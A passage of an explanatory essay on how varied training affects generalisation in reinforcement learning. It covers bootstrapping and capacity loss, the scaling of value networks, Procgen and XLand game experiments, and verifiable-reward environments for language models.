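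These two policies can be very different. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that is best in many of the possible environments can do badly on average, and that the best policy on average may take actions that are not the best in any of them. They illustrate this with a robot that feeds the otters in a zoo. To find them, it can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so it stops looking through windows. If it can read only 80% of the maps in new zoos, looking through windows would work better there, even though it was the worse method in every training zoo.

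Making the agent act more randomly helps less than one might expect. If the agent facing the two doors can't remember its last try, its best policy is to choose door A about 55% of the time. It then makes 0.98 wrong tries on average, compared with 0.4 for an agent that remembers and switches. Random actions also hurt on levels where the agent already knows what to do. In a maze, it should go straight to the exit if it knows the way and wander only if it is lost. Standard ways of adding randomness don't distinguish between these cases.

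Ghosh and colleagues built an algorithm, LEEP, to approximate the better policy. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises them for differing from a combined policy that gives weight to any action that one of the four favours. On new levels, LEEP beat a standard algorithm, PPO, in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of its initial random policy, while LEEP's did not. The researchers call LEEP a crude approximation, and the comparison covers only four games, which they chose because earlier agents had generalised badly in them.

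The theory is more a warning about limited variety than an objection to the thesis. Ghosh and colleagues say that if the robot trained in enough zoos, it could learn to read maps in general, and looking through windows would no longer be the better choice. Variety may also help by giving an agent practice at being wrong. An agent that has memorised 200 signs never opens a wrong door in training, so it gets no such practice. If it keeps meeting signs it can't yet read, some of its first tries will fail, and an agent with a memory can then earn more reward by learning to try another door.

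## Can reinforcement learning train large networks on varied data?

Varied data only helps a network that can learn from it, so training on many environments won't help much if large networks can't learn from reward. Image classifiers and language models generally improved as they grew, but reinforcement learning agents often got worse, so researchers mostly kept the agents' networks small. Most reinforcement learning papers in recent years used about two to five layers, according to *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025).

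### A target that moves

Many reinforcement learning algorithms, including Q-learning, learn a value function, which estimates the reward still to come. The simplest way to learn these estimates is to play each episode to the end, add up the rewards and train the network to predict the total. But the total is noisy because it depends on everything that happens in the episode, and the agent can't learn until the episode ends.

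Temporal-difference learning adjusts the estimate after every step instead. If the agent moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ],

where V is the estimated value, α is the size of the adjustment, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The target is r + γ V(s′), the reward the agent just received plus its discounted estimate for the next situation. Training an estimate towards a target that is partly made of other estimates is called bootstrapping.

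Suppose an agent walks from a hall into a kitchen and then out of the back door, where it gets a reward of 10 and the episode ends. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let the current estimates be 2 for the hall and 4 for the kitchen. Walking into the kitchen brings no reward, so the target for the hall is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the hall's estimate moves halfway there, to 2.8. When the agent goes out of the back door, the target for the kitchen is 10, so the kitchen's estimate rises to 7. The next time the agent walks from the hall into the kitchen, the target for the hall is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, even though the house and the reward are the same. The correct values are 10 for the kitchen and 9 for the hall, and the hall's target keeps changing until the kitchen's estimate settles.

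A neural network makes this worse because both estimates come from the same weights. If the two rooms look alike, an update that raises the hall's estimate from 2 to 2.8, towards its target of 3.6, might also raise the kitchen's estimate from 4 to 4.5. The hall's target would then rise to 4.05. Many algorithms calculate targets from an older copy of the network, so the targets stay fixed until the algorithm refreshes the copy. An image classifier doesn't have this problem because a photograph labelled "cat" keeps that label however the network changes.

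### What happens inside the network

A network can generalise only if learning about one case also changes its output for others. Researchers call this effect interference, even when it helps. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measure it as

ρ = ∇J(x) · ∇J(y),

where ∇J(x) is the gradient of the loss on case x. If ρ is positive, a small training step on x also reduces the loss on y. If it is negative, the step makes y worse. If it is zero, x and y behave like separate entries in a lookup table.

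Bengio and colleagues trained networks on three Atari games. After an update on one moment of play, they measured how much the error changed at moments up to 30 steps before and after. When the network learned from the fixed estimates of an expert agent, the error at nearby moments fell too. With Q-learning, which bootstraps from the network's own estimates, the effect on nearby moments was less than a tenth as large.

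Their explanation is that bootstrapping can give neighbouring moments conflicting errors. Suppose no reward arrives for a while and γ is 1, so the target for each estimate is the next estimate. If successive estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, each is one lower than the next, and a single update can improve them all by raising them. If they are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are just as large, but the 1s should rise and the 2s should fall, and a network that treats neighbouring moments alike can't do both. Bengio and colleagues suspect that this pushes networks towards handling each situation separately, though they say a full explanation is still missing.

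They also linked interference to generalisation by training agents to uncover a picture piece by piece and name what it showed. Given enough training pictures, value-learning agents with less interference tended to have larger generalisation gaps, while ordinary classifiers showed the opposite pattern. But the number of training pictures affected the gap far more than interference did, so more varied data still helped these agents even though they learned by bootstrapping.

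Bootstrapping can also leave much of a network's capacity unused. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined networks that had learned Atari games from recorded play. The layer before the output described each situation with 512 numbers, but by the end of training these often varied in only 20 to 100 independent ways. Scores generally fell as this variation shrank. The loss still occurred with four times as much recorded play, covering many more situations, but not when the network was trained on the rewards that agents had actually collected. This suggests that bootstrapping was the cause.

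In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) tested whether such networks also become worse at learning something new. They took networks from different stages of Atari training and gave each one a random function to learn. In most games, networks from later stages did modestly worse. They also ran a simpler test on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, replacing the targets 30 times. Smaller networks got worse at fitting each new set of targets, but networks with about a million weights got better. Spare capacity may therefore protect a network, so using a larger one could be part of the solution.

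A network can lose its ability to learn even without bootstrapping. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image classifiers on a long series of tasks, each to tell two ImageNet categories apart. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no hidden layers. Varied tasks made these networks worse at learning because the tasks came one after another, whereas a language model in pre-training usually gets its varied data mixed together.

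A reinforcement learning agent can face changing problems even in a fixed environment, because its behaviour determines what it sees. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO, the standard algorithm that Ghosh and colleagues compared with LEEP. The ant's performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Weight decay reduced the damage, and combining it with a method that keeps resetting a few little-used units to random weights worked best.

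### Getting value learning to scale

Several groups have since trained much larger value networks, and one of the simplest changes they made was among the most effective. Value learning normally penalises the square of the error, so an error of 100 points in a high-scoring game has a hundred times as much effect on the weights as an error of 1 point in a low-scoring game. A network trained on both games will therefore mostly learn the high-scoring one.

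In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) replaced this loss with the kind used to classify images. The network assigns a probability to each of a set of possible values, and its estimate is the average of those values, weighted by probability. For example, a target of 6.3 can become a 70% probability of 6 and a 30% probability of 7. The version that worked best spreads each target over about six neighbouring values.

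With the largest networks tested, training with classification instead of the squared error raised scores on sets of Atari tasks to between 1.8 and 2.1 times as high. On 63 variants of Asteroids, increasing the network's size made scores much worse with the squared error but slightly better with classification. Classification seems to help partly because it copes better with noisy targets. In single Atari games, it did better than the squared error when the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, but about equally well when it didn't. The multi-task scores come from the games and variants the agents trained on, so they show that a large network can learn varied tasks but not that it generalises to others.

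*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) includes tests on new games. It trained a single network to play 40 Atari games from recordings of other agents, using a classification loss, a larger image network and a layer that fixes the overall size of the network's features. The recorded play averaged 51% of human performance, but the network reached 77.8%, and larger networks did better.

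After training on 40 games, this network couldn't play a new one straight away, because each game had its own output layer. With further training on a small amount of recorded play from five new games, it scored 45% higher on average than the same kind of network starting from random weights. It also adapted quickly to altered versions of three familiar games, such as a version of Breakout in which the bricks are invisible except just after the ball hits one. But when it had to learn a new game by playing it, the earlier training didn't help much. The researchers suspect that the network hadn't learned how to explore.

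In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025), agents learned by acting in their environments, without recordings from experts. Their value networks had up to a billion weights, and the benchmarks contained 283 tasks, including robot control and Atari games. Besides the classification loss, the method uses a design that keeps large networks stable. It also gives the network a task embedding, a short list of learned numbers that identifies the current task.

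Agents trained on a single task stopped improving once their networks reached about 64 million weights, while those trained on several tasks kept improving beyond 250 million. This is close to the prediction in Gwern's essay, since a larger network became useful once it had more to learn. It also suggests that some of the earlier failures came from giving large networks too little variety. But variety alone wasn't enough, because standard networks still got worse as they grew, even when trained on several tasks.

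Nauman and colleagues also tested whether training on more tasks helps an agent learn new ones. They trained a simulated humanoid on three, six or nine movement tasks and then trained it further on three others. Its final performance on the new tasks rose with both the number of earlier tasks and the size of the network. However, the agents practised every task for a million steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of more practice.

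Their best result on unseen cases came from a simulated robot hand trained to handle 85 differently shaped objects. They gave it 29 new objects and, without training the network further, used only 300 steps of experience to choose the most suitable of the embeddings it had already learned. The hand succeeded more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence that value learning can generalise to new values of a feature that varied in training, as in the purple pyramid example. It is weaker evidence that value learning can generalise to new rules, because the hand and the kind of task stayed the same.

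Another approach is to train a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Nauman and colleagues compared their method with TD-MPC2, which uses a world model and learned 80 robot tasks from recordings of experts. Their billion-weight network matched TD-MPC2 with almost a hundred times less experience when it could collect its own, but did slightly worse when both learned only from recordings. World models may therefore have an advantage when an agent can't collect new data. The comparison covered only the 80 training tasks and didn't measure transfer to new tasks.

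Wang and Bortkiewicz trained agents without any rewards to reach goals in simulated movement and object-handling tasks, using a contrastive method from the same broad family as CLIP's. Deepening the networks to as many as 1,024 layers improved performance by 2 to 50 times, and the deeper networks also learned different kinds of behaviour. This shows that very deep networks can learn from an agent's own exploration, but better scores at reaching goals don't by themselves show that an agent will cope with new tasks.

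### Copying instead of trying

Imitation learning, which trains a network to predict what recorded agents or people did, also avoids the problems of value learning. DeepMind trained Gato (2022) this way on large collections of mostly expert behaviour. Because the recorded actions are fixed targets, large networks can learn from varied recordings with the methods that already work for text.

The Decision Transformer uses the approach Eric Jang recommends. During training, the network's input includes how much reward each recorded run went on to collect, and the user later specifies a high reward. Jang helped develop a version that plays many Atari games.

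The 2022 experiments compared the Decision Transformer with value learning on 40 Atari games. On recordings that included a lot of good play, the Decision Transformer reached 111.8% of human performance and value learning reached 114.1%. This small difference could be due to chance, because the main experiments ran each method only once. On the weaker recordings, which averaged 51% of human performance, the Decision Transformer reached 30.6% and value learning reached 77.8%.

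Value learning did better with weak recordings because it can combine the good parts of different runs. In a game with two halves, for example, one recording might show the agent collecting 50 points in the first half and none in the second. Another might show it reaching the same halfway point with no points and then collecting 50. Neither run scored 100, so a network that imitates has no complete example to follow when someone asks for 100 points. Temporal-difference learning estimates from the second recording that the halfway point is worth 50. It then adds this to the 50 points collected in the first half of the first recording, so the start is worth 100 if γ is 1.

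Imitation therefore requires existing good behaviour to copy. This is a serious limitation for the thesis, because every new environment needs competent players as well as rules and a reward. Another option is to train a separate agent on each task by reinforcement learning and have one network imitate them all. But the separate agents can't learn from one another's experience, so the system loses some of the benefit of variety during reinforcement learning.

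### Why language models avoid part of the problem

Reinforcement learning on language models mostly uses policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly and don't have to choose actions from estimated values. The simplest form changes the weights θ in proportion to

G × ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and G is the total reward that followed. A high reward makes the actions more likely.

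Suppose a model tries a maths problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25. A common method subtracts this average from each reward, so the right attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. These weights depend on the results from the program that checked the answers, not on the model's own estimate of how well it would do, so there is no bootstrapped target that moves as the network changes.

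Policy gradients also seem to leave networks better able to generalise than temporal differences do. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, a 2022 thesis by Lyle, reports that networks trained by temporal differences update much like a lookup table, while in networks trained by policy gradients, an update in one situation has a larger effect on what the policy does in others.

Other difficulties remain. The simulated ant's performance collapsed under PPO, a policy-gradient method that developers have used on language models. The training data still change as the policy changes, and each attempt still yields little information. Language models do have the advantage of pre-training, which gives a large network useful features before it receives its first reward.

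Training of this kind can now use a great deal of computing power with predictable results. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, modelled how a language model's success rate rises during reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field, gives their formula as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

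where R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the computing power used so far, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. C_mid is the amount of computing power that brings half of the possible gain, and B controls how quickly the gain arrives.

For example, a model that starts at 40% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours, would reach 50% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 55% after 30,000 and 58% after 90,000. (One GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.) The last 60,000 hours would add only three points, and further training on the same set-up would never take the model past 60%.

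Khatri and colleagues based their method on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. In one run of 100,000 GPU-hours, performance closely followed a curve they had fitted to the early part of the run. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can train large language models stably for a long time. But the curve describes further training under one set-up, so it doesn't predict how the model would do in environments with different rules.

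The formula also separates changes that speed up learning from changes that raise the ceiling. According to the survey, larger batches and longer answers raised the ceiling but slowed progress at first. A larger model helped most. A model made of many specialised parts overtook one with 8 billion weights after using a sixth as much computing power for reinforcement learning.

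## How much variety do game-playing agents need before they generalise?

Games are good for measuring how much variety an agent needs, because a program can generate as many levels as an experiment needs. Researchers can train one agent on a hundred levels and another on a hundred thousand, then compare them on levels that neither has played. Most of the agents in this work started from random weights, so pre-training can't explain their performance on new levels.

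### A handful of levels

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a simple version of *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the player has to find a key and leave through a door before an enemy kills it. An agent that trained only on the first of five human-designed levels scored 6.97 there, out of a possible 8, but between −0.58 and 0.07 on the other four. An agent that pressed buttons at random scored between −0.11 and 0.18 on those four, so the trained agent had learned almost nothing that helped on them. An agent that trained on four of the levels scored about 7 to 8 on each of them and 1.91 on the fifth.

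The researchers then had a program generate a new level for every episode, making the levels harder as the agent improved. These agents scored 4.28 out of 6.87 on new generated levels of the highest difficulty, while agents trained for the same amount of time on the four human-designed levels scored 2.37.

Agents that learn to play generated levels don't always learn to play the game in general. In Frogs, a version of the arcade game *Frogger*, agents won 57% of the hardest generated levels but none of the human-designed ones. One of the human-designed levels has a river in the player's starting row, which the generator never produces, but Justesen and colleagues couldn't fully explain the failures on the others. In Solarfox, where the player collects gems and dodges bullets, agents did about as well on human-designed levels as on generated ones. So even when only the level changes, success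 can depend on whether the generator produces levels like those in the test.

A competition based on the same collection of games gave entrants two levels of each game for training and kept three hidden. Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020) report in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* that even the best entries did no better on the hidden levels than an agent acting at random. They also found that adding variety to a tiny training set can stop an agent from learning at all. Their agents never won after training on two Zelda levels with three types of enemy, but consistently finished levels after training on another two with fewer types.

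### Counting levels

Four levels are clearly too few. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) tested how many are enough using CoinRun, a game in which the player has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right of the level. They trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, with a new level in almost every episode. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so the differences between them came from variety and not from extra practice.

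They ran a similar experiment with mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares, where the agent sees only a nine-by-nine patch around itself. This is the percentage of levels that the agents solved:

| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
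| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

The number of levels an agent needs varies from game to game. The generalisation gap had nearly disappeared by 16,000 levels in CoinRun, but not until about 128,000 in the mazes, although a maze looks like the simpler game. One difference is that an agent in a maze has to remember where it has been, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the memory component they used generalises poorly.

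The number also depends on the network and the training method. The CoinRun figures in the table come from the deeper of two networks. The shallower one solved only 87.6% of new levels after training on 16,000. With a fixed set of 500 levels, several techniques that keep image classifiers from memorising also helped the agents, including weight decay and altering the images. Adding randomness to the agents' actions helped more than any of these. (Because the coin is always at the far right, none of these scores can show whether an agent learned to look for the coin or just to go right.)

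### Sixteen games

Results from two or three games might not hold for others, so much of the same team built Procgen, a set of 16 games. Each game's generator varies the layout, pictures, and where and when enemies appear. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) made training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for each game. They trained agents on each set for 200 million steps with PPO and tested them on held-out levels.

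In almost every game, agents trained on a small set of levels played those levels much better than new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. An agent trained on 10,000 levels plays new levels better than one trained on 100, even though it practises each level for an average of only 20,000 steps instead of 2 million. Agents were only starting to generalise at 500 levels, the number that Cobbe and colleagues recommend for comparing methods.

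The researchers also imitated the usual Atari set-up, in which an agent always starts from the same point. The agents played a game's levels in a fixed order, moving on when they finished a level and going back to the start when they failed. The sequence could go on indefinitely, but the agents rarely got past the twentieth level, so in practice they trained on about 20. Most learned to get through the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

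Larger networks learned faster and generalised better on Procgen, even though reinforcement learning agents have often got worse as their networks grew. Widening a network to give it about four and then 16 times as many weights helped each time. A small network of the kind commonly used for Atari almost completely failed to learn. These results fit the later finding by Nauman and colleagues that large networks are more useful when agents have more to learn.

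Rainbow, a value-learning method descended from DQN, learned almost nothing on the varied levels with its usual settings. Cobbe and colleagues guessed that the variety made its gradients too noisy. Averaging the gradients from eight parallel workers improved its performance greatly, though it still did worse than PPO in many of the games. These results support Eric Jang's complaint that varied tasks make the gradients in reinforcement learning noisier, but they also show that more averaging can help.

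All of these tests changed the level and kept the rules. Procgen's 16 games have different rules, but each agent was trained and tested on a single game. The results are good evidence for the mildest version of the thesis, that training on varied levels helps an agent play new levels of the same game, and they show that this can require a lot of variety. They provide no evidence about whether learning 15 of the games would help with the sixteenth.

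### Why more levels raised training scores

In many Procgen games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised agents' scores on the training levels. This is odd, because image classifiers usually do worse on their training data as the training set grows.

The effect is clearest in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version of CoinRun with several coins scattered over a larger level. Agents trained on 100 levels scored an average of 14.0 on those levels. The average training score fell to 10.4 with 1,600 levels, as one would expect if the agents were memorising, then rose to about 15 with 409,600. The score on new levels rose throughout, from 2.2 to about 15.

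Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an "implicit curriculum". Some generated levels are much easier than others. An agent that learns to dodge a monster on an easy level can use the same skill on a hard one, but only if it has learned a general skill rather than memorised which buttons to press. More levels make memorising less useful and general skills more likely, and these skills help across the whole training set. They also let the agent reach new data, since an agent that dies at the first monster never gets to practise the rest of the level.

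Cobbe and colleagues suggest the curriculum as an explanation but didn't test it by removing the easy levels. Justesen and colleagues had already run a similar test. In Frogs, agents that trained only on the hardest levels won none of them, while those that began with easy levels and moved up won 57%. The same method failed in Boulderdash, a digging game with falling rocks, because the agents couldn't get from the easy levels to the harder ones. They never got beyond a difficulty of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they did worse on the hardest levels than agents that had trained on those levels from the start.

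### A richer view of the same task

Training can vary in more than the number of levels. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) studied how the number of objects and the agent's view of them affect generalisation. Their agent moved around a simulated three-dimensional room and followed instructions such as "find a toothbrush". It practised finding every object but lifting only some of them. When told to lift one of the others, it succeeded almost every time. In a similar test, it put objects on a bed or a tray with over 90% accuracy, although it had only practised lifting those objects.

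The word "not" was harder. The room contained two objects, and an instruction such as "find a not box" meant going to the other one. The agent practised finding every object but used "not" with only some of their names:

| Names practised with "not" | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with other names |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

With six names, the agent scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so it tended to go to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a list of the other objects it had practised with, which wouldn't help it interpret "not" with an unfamiliar name. With 100 names, it did something closer to applying a rule, though it was still wrong about one time in five.

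The researchers then kept the task the same and changed the agent's surroundings. One group of agents worked in a flat grid, which they saw in full from above, and another in the three-dimensional room. Both groups learned to put three objects on a bed and were then tested on seven others. Both got 99% in training, but on the new objects the agents in the grid succeeded 40% of the time and those in the room 63%. When the researchers made the grid scroll to keep the agent at the centre of its view, success on the new objects rose to 60%. A likely reason is that an object one step to the left then looks the same wherever the agent is standing, so the agent has less to learn about perception. Each group had only five agents and their scores varied a good deal, but both improvements were statistically significant.

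Hill and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning directly with supervised learning. A classifier looked at a still picture of two objects and chose the one that matched a description such as "red ball". An agent with almost the same network learned to walk up to the right object. On new combinations of colour and shape, the classifier got 80% right and the agent 100%. The researchers think the agent did better because it saw each object from many distances and angles as it moved.

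If they are right, varying the viewpoint improved generalisation to new combinations of colour and shape. This goes beyond Shah's rule, which covers only robustness to changes in the feature that varied. However, the agent also saw many more images than the classifier and saw the objects from closer up, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that learning from reward always generalises worse than learning from labels.

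### XLand

The room experiments changed the instruction, but each test still used a verb and objects that the agent had practised separately. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) varied goals on a much larger scale. Its three-dimensional world, XLand, generates the landscape, the positions of the objects and a separate goal for each of up to three players. Each goal combines simple relations, such as being near something, holding it or seeing it. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is not to be seen. An episode lasts 900 steps, or about two minutes, and a player earns one point for each step on which its goal is satisfied.

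XLand can generate more than 10³⁷ different two-player games from about 200 basic relations, and even a small nine-by-nine world has more than 10¹⁶ possible landscapes. These numbers come from combining a few parts. The movable objects come in three colours and four shapes, and the controls and physics never change. If a network can learn the parts and combine them, it may need to learn far less than the number of games suggests, as with Uselis and colleagues' pictures made of styles and animals.

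XLand therefore varies levels and tasks much more than rules. The other players are a partial exception. Stooke and colleagues point out that, to any one player, the others are part of how the world responds, so a new kind of opponent counts as a new environment, as the frozen paddle did in Pong.

### Choosing what to practise

Sampling tasks at random from this huge range didn't work, because most were too easy or too hard for the agent to learn from. The researchers therefore tested each proposed task by running the agent on it ten times, along with a policy that acted at random. They used the task for training only if the agent rarely did very well on it, the agent usually beat the random policy, and the random policy didn't do well. One possible setting rejects any task where the agent scores more than 450 out of 900 in any of its ten runs. As the agent improves, tasks it has mastered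 drop out and harder ones become useful.

Several agents trained side by side, each with its own settings for the filter. From time to time, a copy of a clearly better agent, with slightly altered settings, replaced a worse one. Training ran for five generations, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. In the first two generations, agents earned reward for achieving a goal and then for undoing it, which made them explore.

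Agents that used the task filter and the exploration reward earned at least some reward in 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps, but agents without either learned nothing meaningful. In a later experiment, removing the task filter reduced the agents' score on the tasks they found difficult by about 65%. Whether the same supply of varied tasks produced a capable agent therefore depended on which tasks the agent practised and when. The thesis that enough variety leads to generalisation leaves this out, which is a serious omission for reinforcement learning.

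### What the XLand agent could do

The main test consisted of 1,678 pairs of worlds and games, each with seven different sets of fellow players. The researchers kept these pairs, and others very similar to them, out of training. The final agent earned some reward in every task that wasn't impossible. This required satisfying the goal for only one step out of 900, but the agent usually did much better. On 42 separate tasks that people had designed, it averaged 585 points out of at most 900.

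The hand-designed tasks included capture the flag, hide and seek, and king of the hill, none of which had appeared in training. Some put the agent in situations that the generator couldn't produce. In one, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp, although in training there was always a way up. It threw objects around until a slab landed partly on the upper floor, froze the slab in place with one of XLand's gadgets, and walked up it. In another, it had to arrange three cubes so that the purple one was near the other two but those two weren't near each other. It shuffled them for almost a minute until they were correctly arranged, then stopped. The agent doesn't observe its reward, so it had to recognise from what it saw that it had succeeded.

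Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may fall back on this kind of experimenting when it doesn't understand a situation. They don't claim that the agent meant to build a ramp, since it may just have been throwing objects around.

The agent still failed some tasks. When a chasm separated it from its target, it fell in, probably because no place in training had been impossible to leave, and it couldn't get out. It also failed when it had to build more than one ramp, and when it had to lead another player to a particular floor. That player was following it around, which the agent could have discovered by moving about and watching, but it didn't try.

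Further training fixed some of this quickly. The researchers trained the agent on some of the hand-designed tasks for another 100 million steps (about 30 minutes) each. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum. New agents given the same amount of training averaged 9% and scored nothing on most of the tasks. After the further training, the agent could lead the other player to the right floor.

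Varied training in XLand gave the agent skills that it could reuse in new tasks. The experiments don't show how much variety was necessary, because they compared training methods rather than larger and smaller collections of tasks. The agent was also tested only within XLand.

### Early general agents or experts in XLand?

Readers of the XLand results disagreed about what the agents had learned. Some saw a weak, early form of general agent. They compared it with GPT-1, OpenAI's first and smallest GPT model, and expected that larger networks, longer training and more varied worlds would steadily make such agents more capable. On this view, the simplicity of the agent's strategies was encouraging, because moving things around until something works is useful in many places, and an agent that has learned when to do it should adapt quickly to other simulated worlds.

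Sceptics replied that the agents had practised with the same physics for billions of steps, so the tests showed only that they could pursue new goals in a world they knew well. One answer was that humans also evolved under a single set of physical laws. But people still have to learn how particular things behave, such as hot metal or a new machine, and they do so with far less practice.

Shah took the sceptical side in the Alignment Newsletter. He thought that the agents had learned general strategies for one class of games in XLand, and he rejected the idea that they had learned general strategies for solving problems. Besides expecting them to fail outside XLand, he predicted that they would fail at goals that XLand's system of relations can't express, such as moving all the pyramids near each other. (He admits that this is partly obvious, since the agents had never come across the word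 "all".)

He supported this by comparing XLand with an earlier hide-and-seek project, whose agents had a fixed objective and less varied worlds. Most of the variety came from the strategies the agents used against each other, of which there were fewer than ten. The hide-and-seek agents couldn't learn new tasks quickly with further training, while XLand's could. The comparison fits Shah's view that varied training helps agents generalise along the dimensions that were varied, but the two projects also differed in many other ways.

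Shah also called the XLand work impressive and thought the same techniques might produce useful agents in broader, more realistic worlds. He and the optimists could therefore agree that a more varied XLand would produce a more capable agent, but they disagreed about whether skills learned under one set of rules would carry over to another.

The chasm example supports Shah's view, because places with no way out never appeared in training and the agent behaved as if they didn't exist. The improvised ramp is harder for him to explain, because the agent never had to make its own way up in training. But it is one example, luck seems to have played a part, and the agent failed when it needed several ramps. The rapid improvement with further training only partly supports the optimists' view, since that training also took place in XLand.

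Shah also asked what should count as a separate environment. Melting Pot, a set of tests for groups of agents, has about 20 different games and about 100 test scenarios. Shah thought this was far too little variety to train a general agent, since agents need between 500 and 10,000 Procgen levels to generalise decently. He regarded Procgen and XLand as each more like a single Melting Pot game with unlimited scenarios. If that's right, XLand's 10³⁷ games amount to roughly one environment, and its results are little help in working out how many environments an agent needs before it can cope with a new one.

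### Learning over several attempts

The XLand tests mostly measured how an agent did on its first attempt. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) measured whether an agent called AdA improved when it could try the same new task several times. AdA and a group of human players tried 30 held-out, hand-designed tasks, and the median scores of both rose with more attempts. AdA's scores often rose at least as steeply as the human players', especially over the first few attempts. Over a larger number of attempts, AdA improved on more than 80% of the tasks.

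The agent in the room with two doors lacked this ability when it kept trying the same locked door. The result also gives some support to the readers who thought trial and error could become a general skill.

But similar rates of improvement don't mean that AdA learns as people do in general. AdA had trained extensively for this kind of task, whereas the human players brought experience from the rest of their lives. The tests again changed the task, so they don't show whether AdA could adapt to a world with unfamiliar rules.

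Later work has pursued general agents in other simulated worlds. *Kinetix* (2024) investigates training agents on an open-ended range of physics-based control tasks, and *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents a generalist agent for virtual worlds. To test Shah's prediction, an agent would have to face controls, physics or observations that differed from those in its training.

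## Do language models trained in more environments do better in unseen ones?

The game experiments tested new levels and goals far more than new rules. Testing new rules requires many environments, which are easier to build for a language model than for an agent that plays from images. If the model only has to read a problem and write an answer, an environment can be a short program that generates problems and checks answers. Researchers call training on such programs reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

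### Learning from one sorting problem

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 of these environments by hand for *RLVE*. In one, the model has to sort a list of numbers. A program generates a list, such as 42, 7, 19, 88, 3, and inserts it into a standard instruction. In these experiments, the model then writes 16 separate answers to the same problem. It can't run code, so it has to reason in words.

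The environment can run code, so it sorts the list correctly and scores each answer against the result. An answer of the right length earns

(x / N)¹⁰,

where N is the length of the list and x is how many numbers are in the right place. The power of 10 means that a near miss earns almost nothing. A list of the wrong length earns −0.5, and an answer with no readable list earns −1. Suppose the model makes four attempts:

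| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 7 19 42 88 | 1 | +1.12 |
| 3 7 42 19 88 | 0.006 | +0.13 |
| 3 7 19 42 | −0.5 | −0.38 |
| No list | −1 | −0.88 |

As in the earlier maths example, training makes answers that beat the average reward (−0.12 here) more likely and the others less likely, so the second answer becomes slightly more likely even though it is wrong. If all the attempts had earned the same reward, every number in the last column would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. Zeng and colleagues' training method discards such problems and draws new ones.

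Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so an environment can set problems that it doesn't have to solve. To make a Sudoku, it hides some of the numbers in a completed grid, then checks the model's answer against the rules. To make an integration problem, it generates a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate.

### Keeping the problems hard enough

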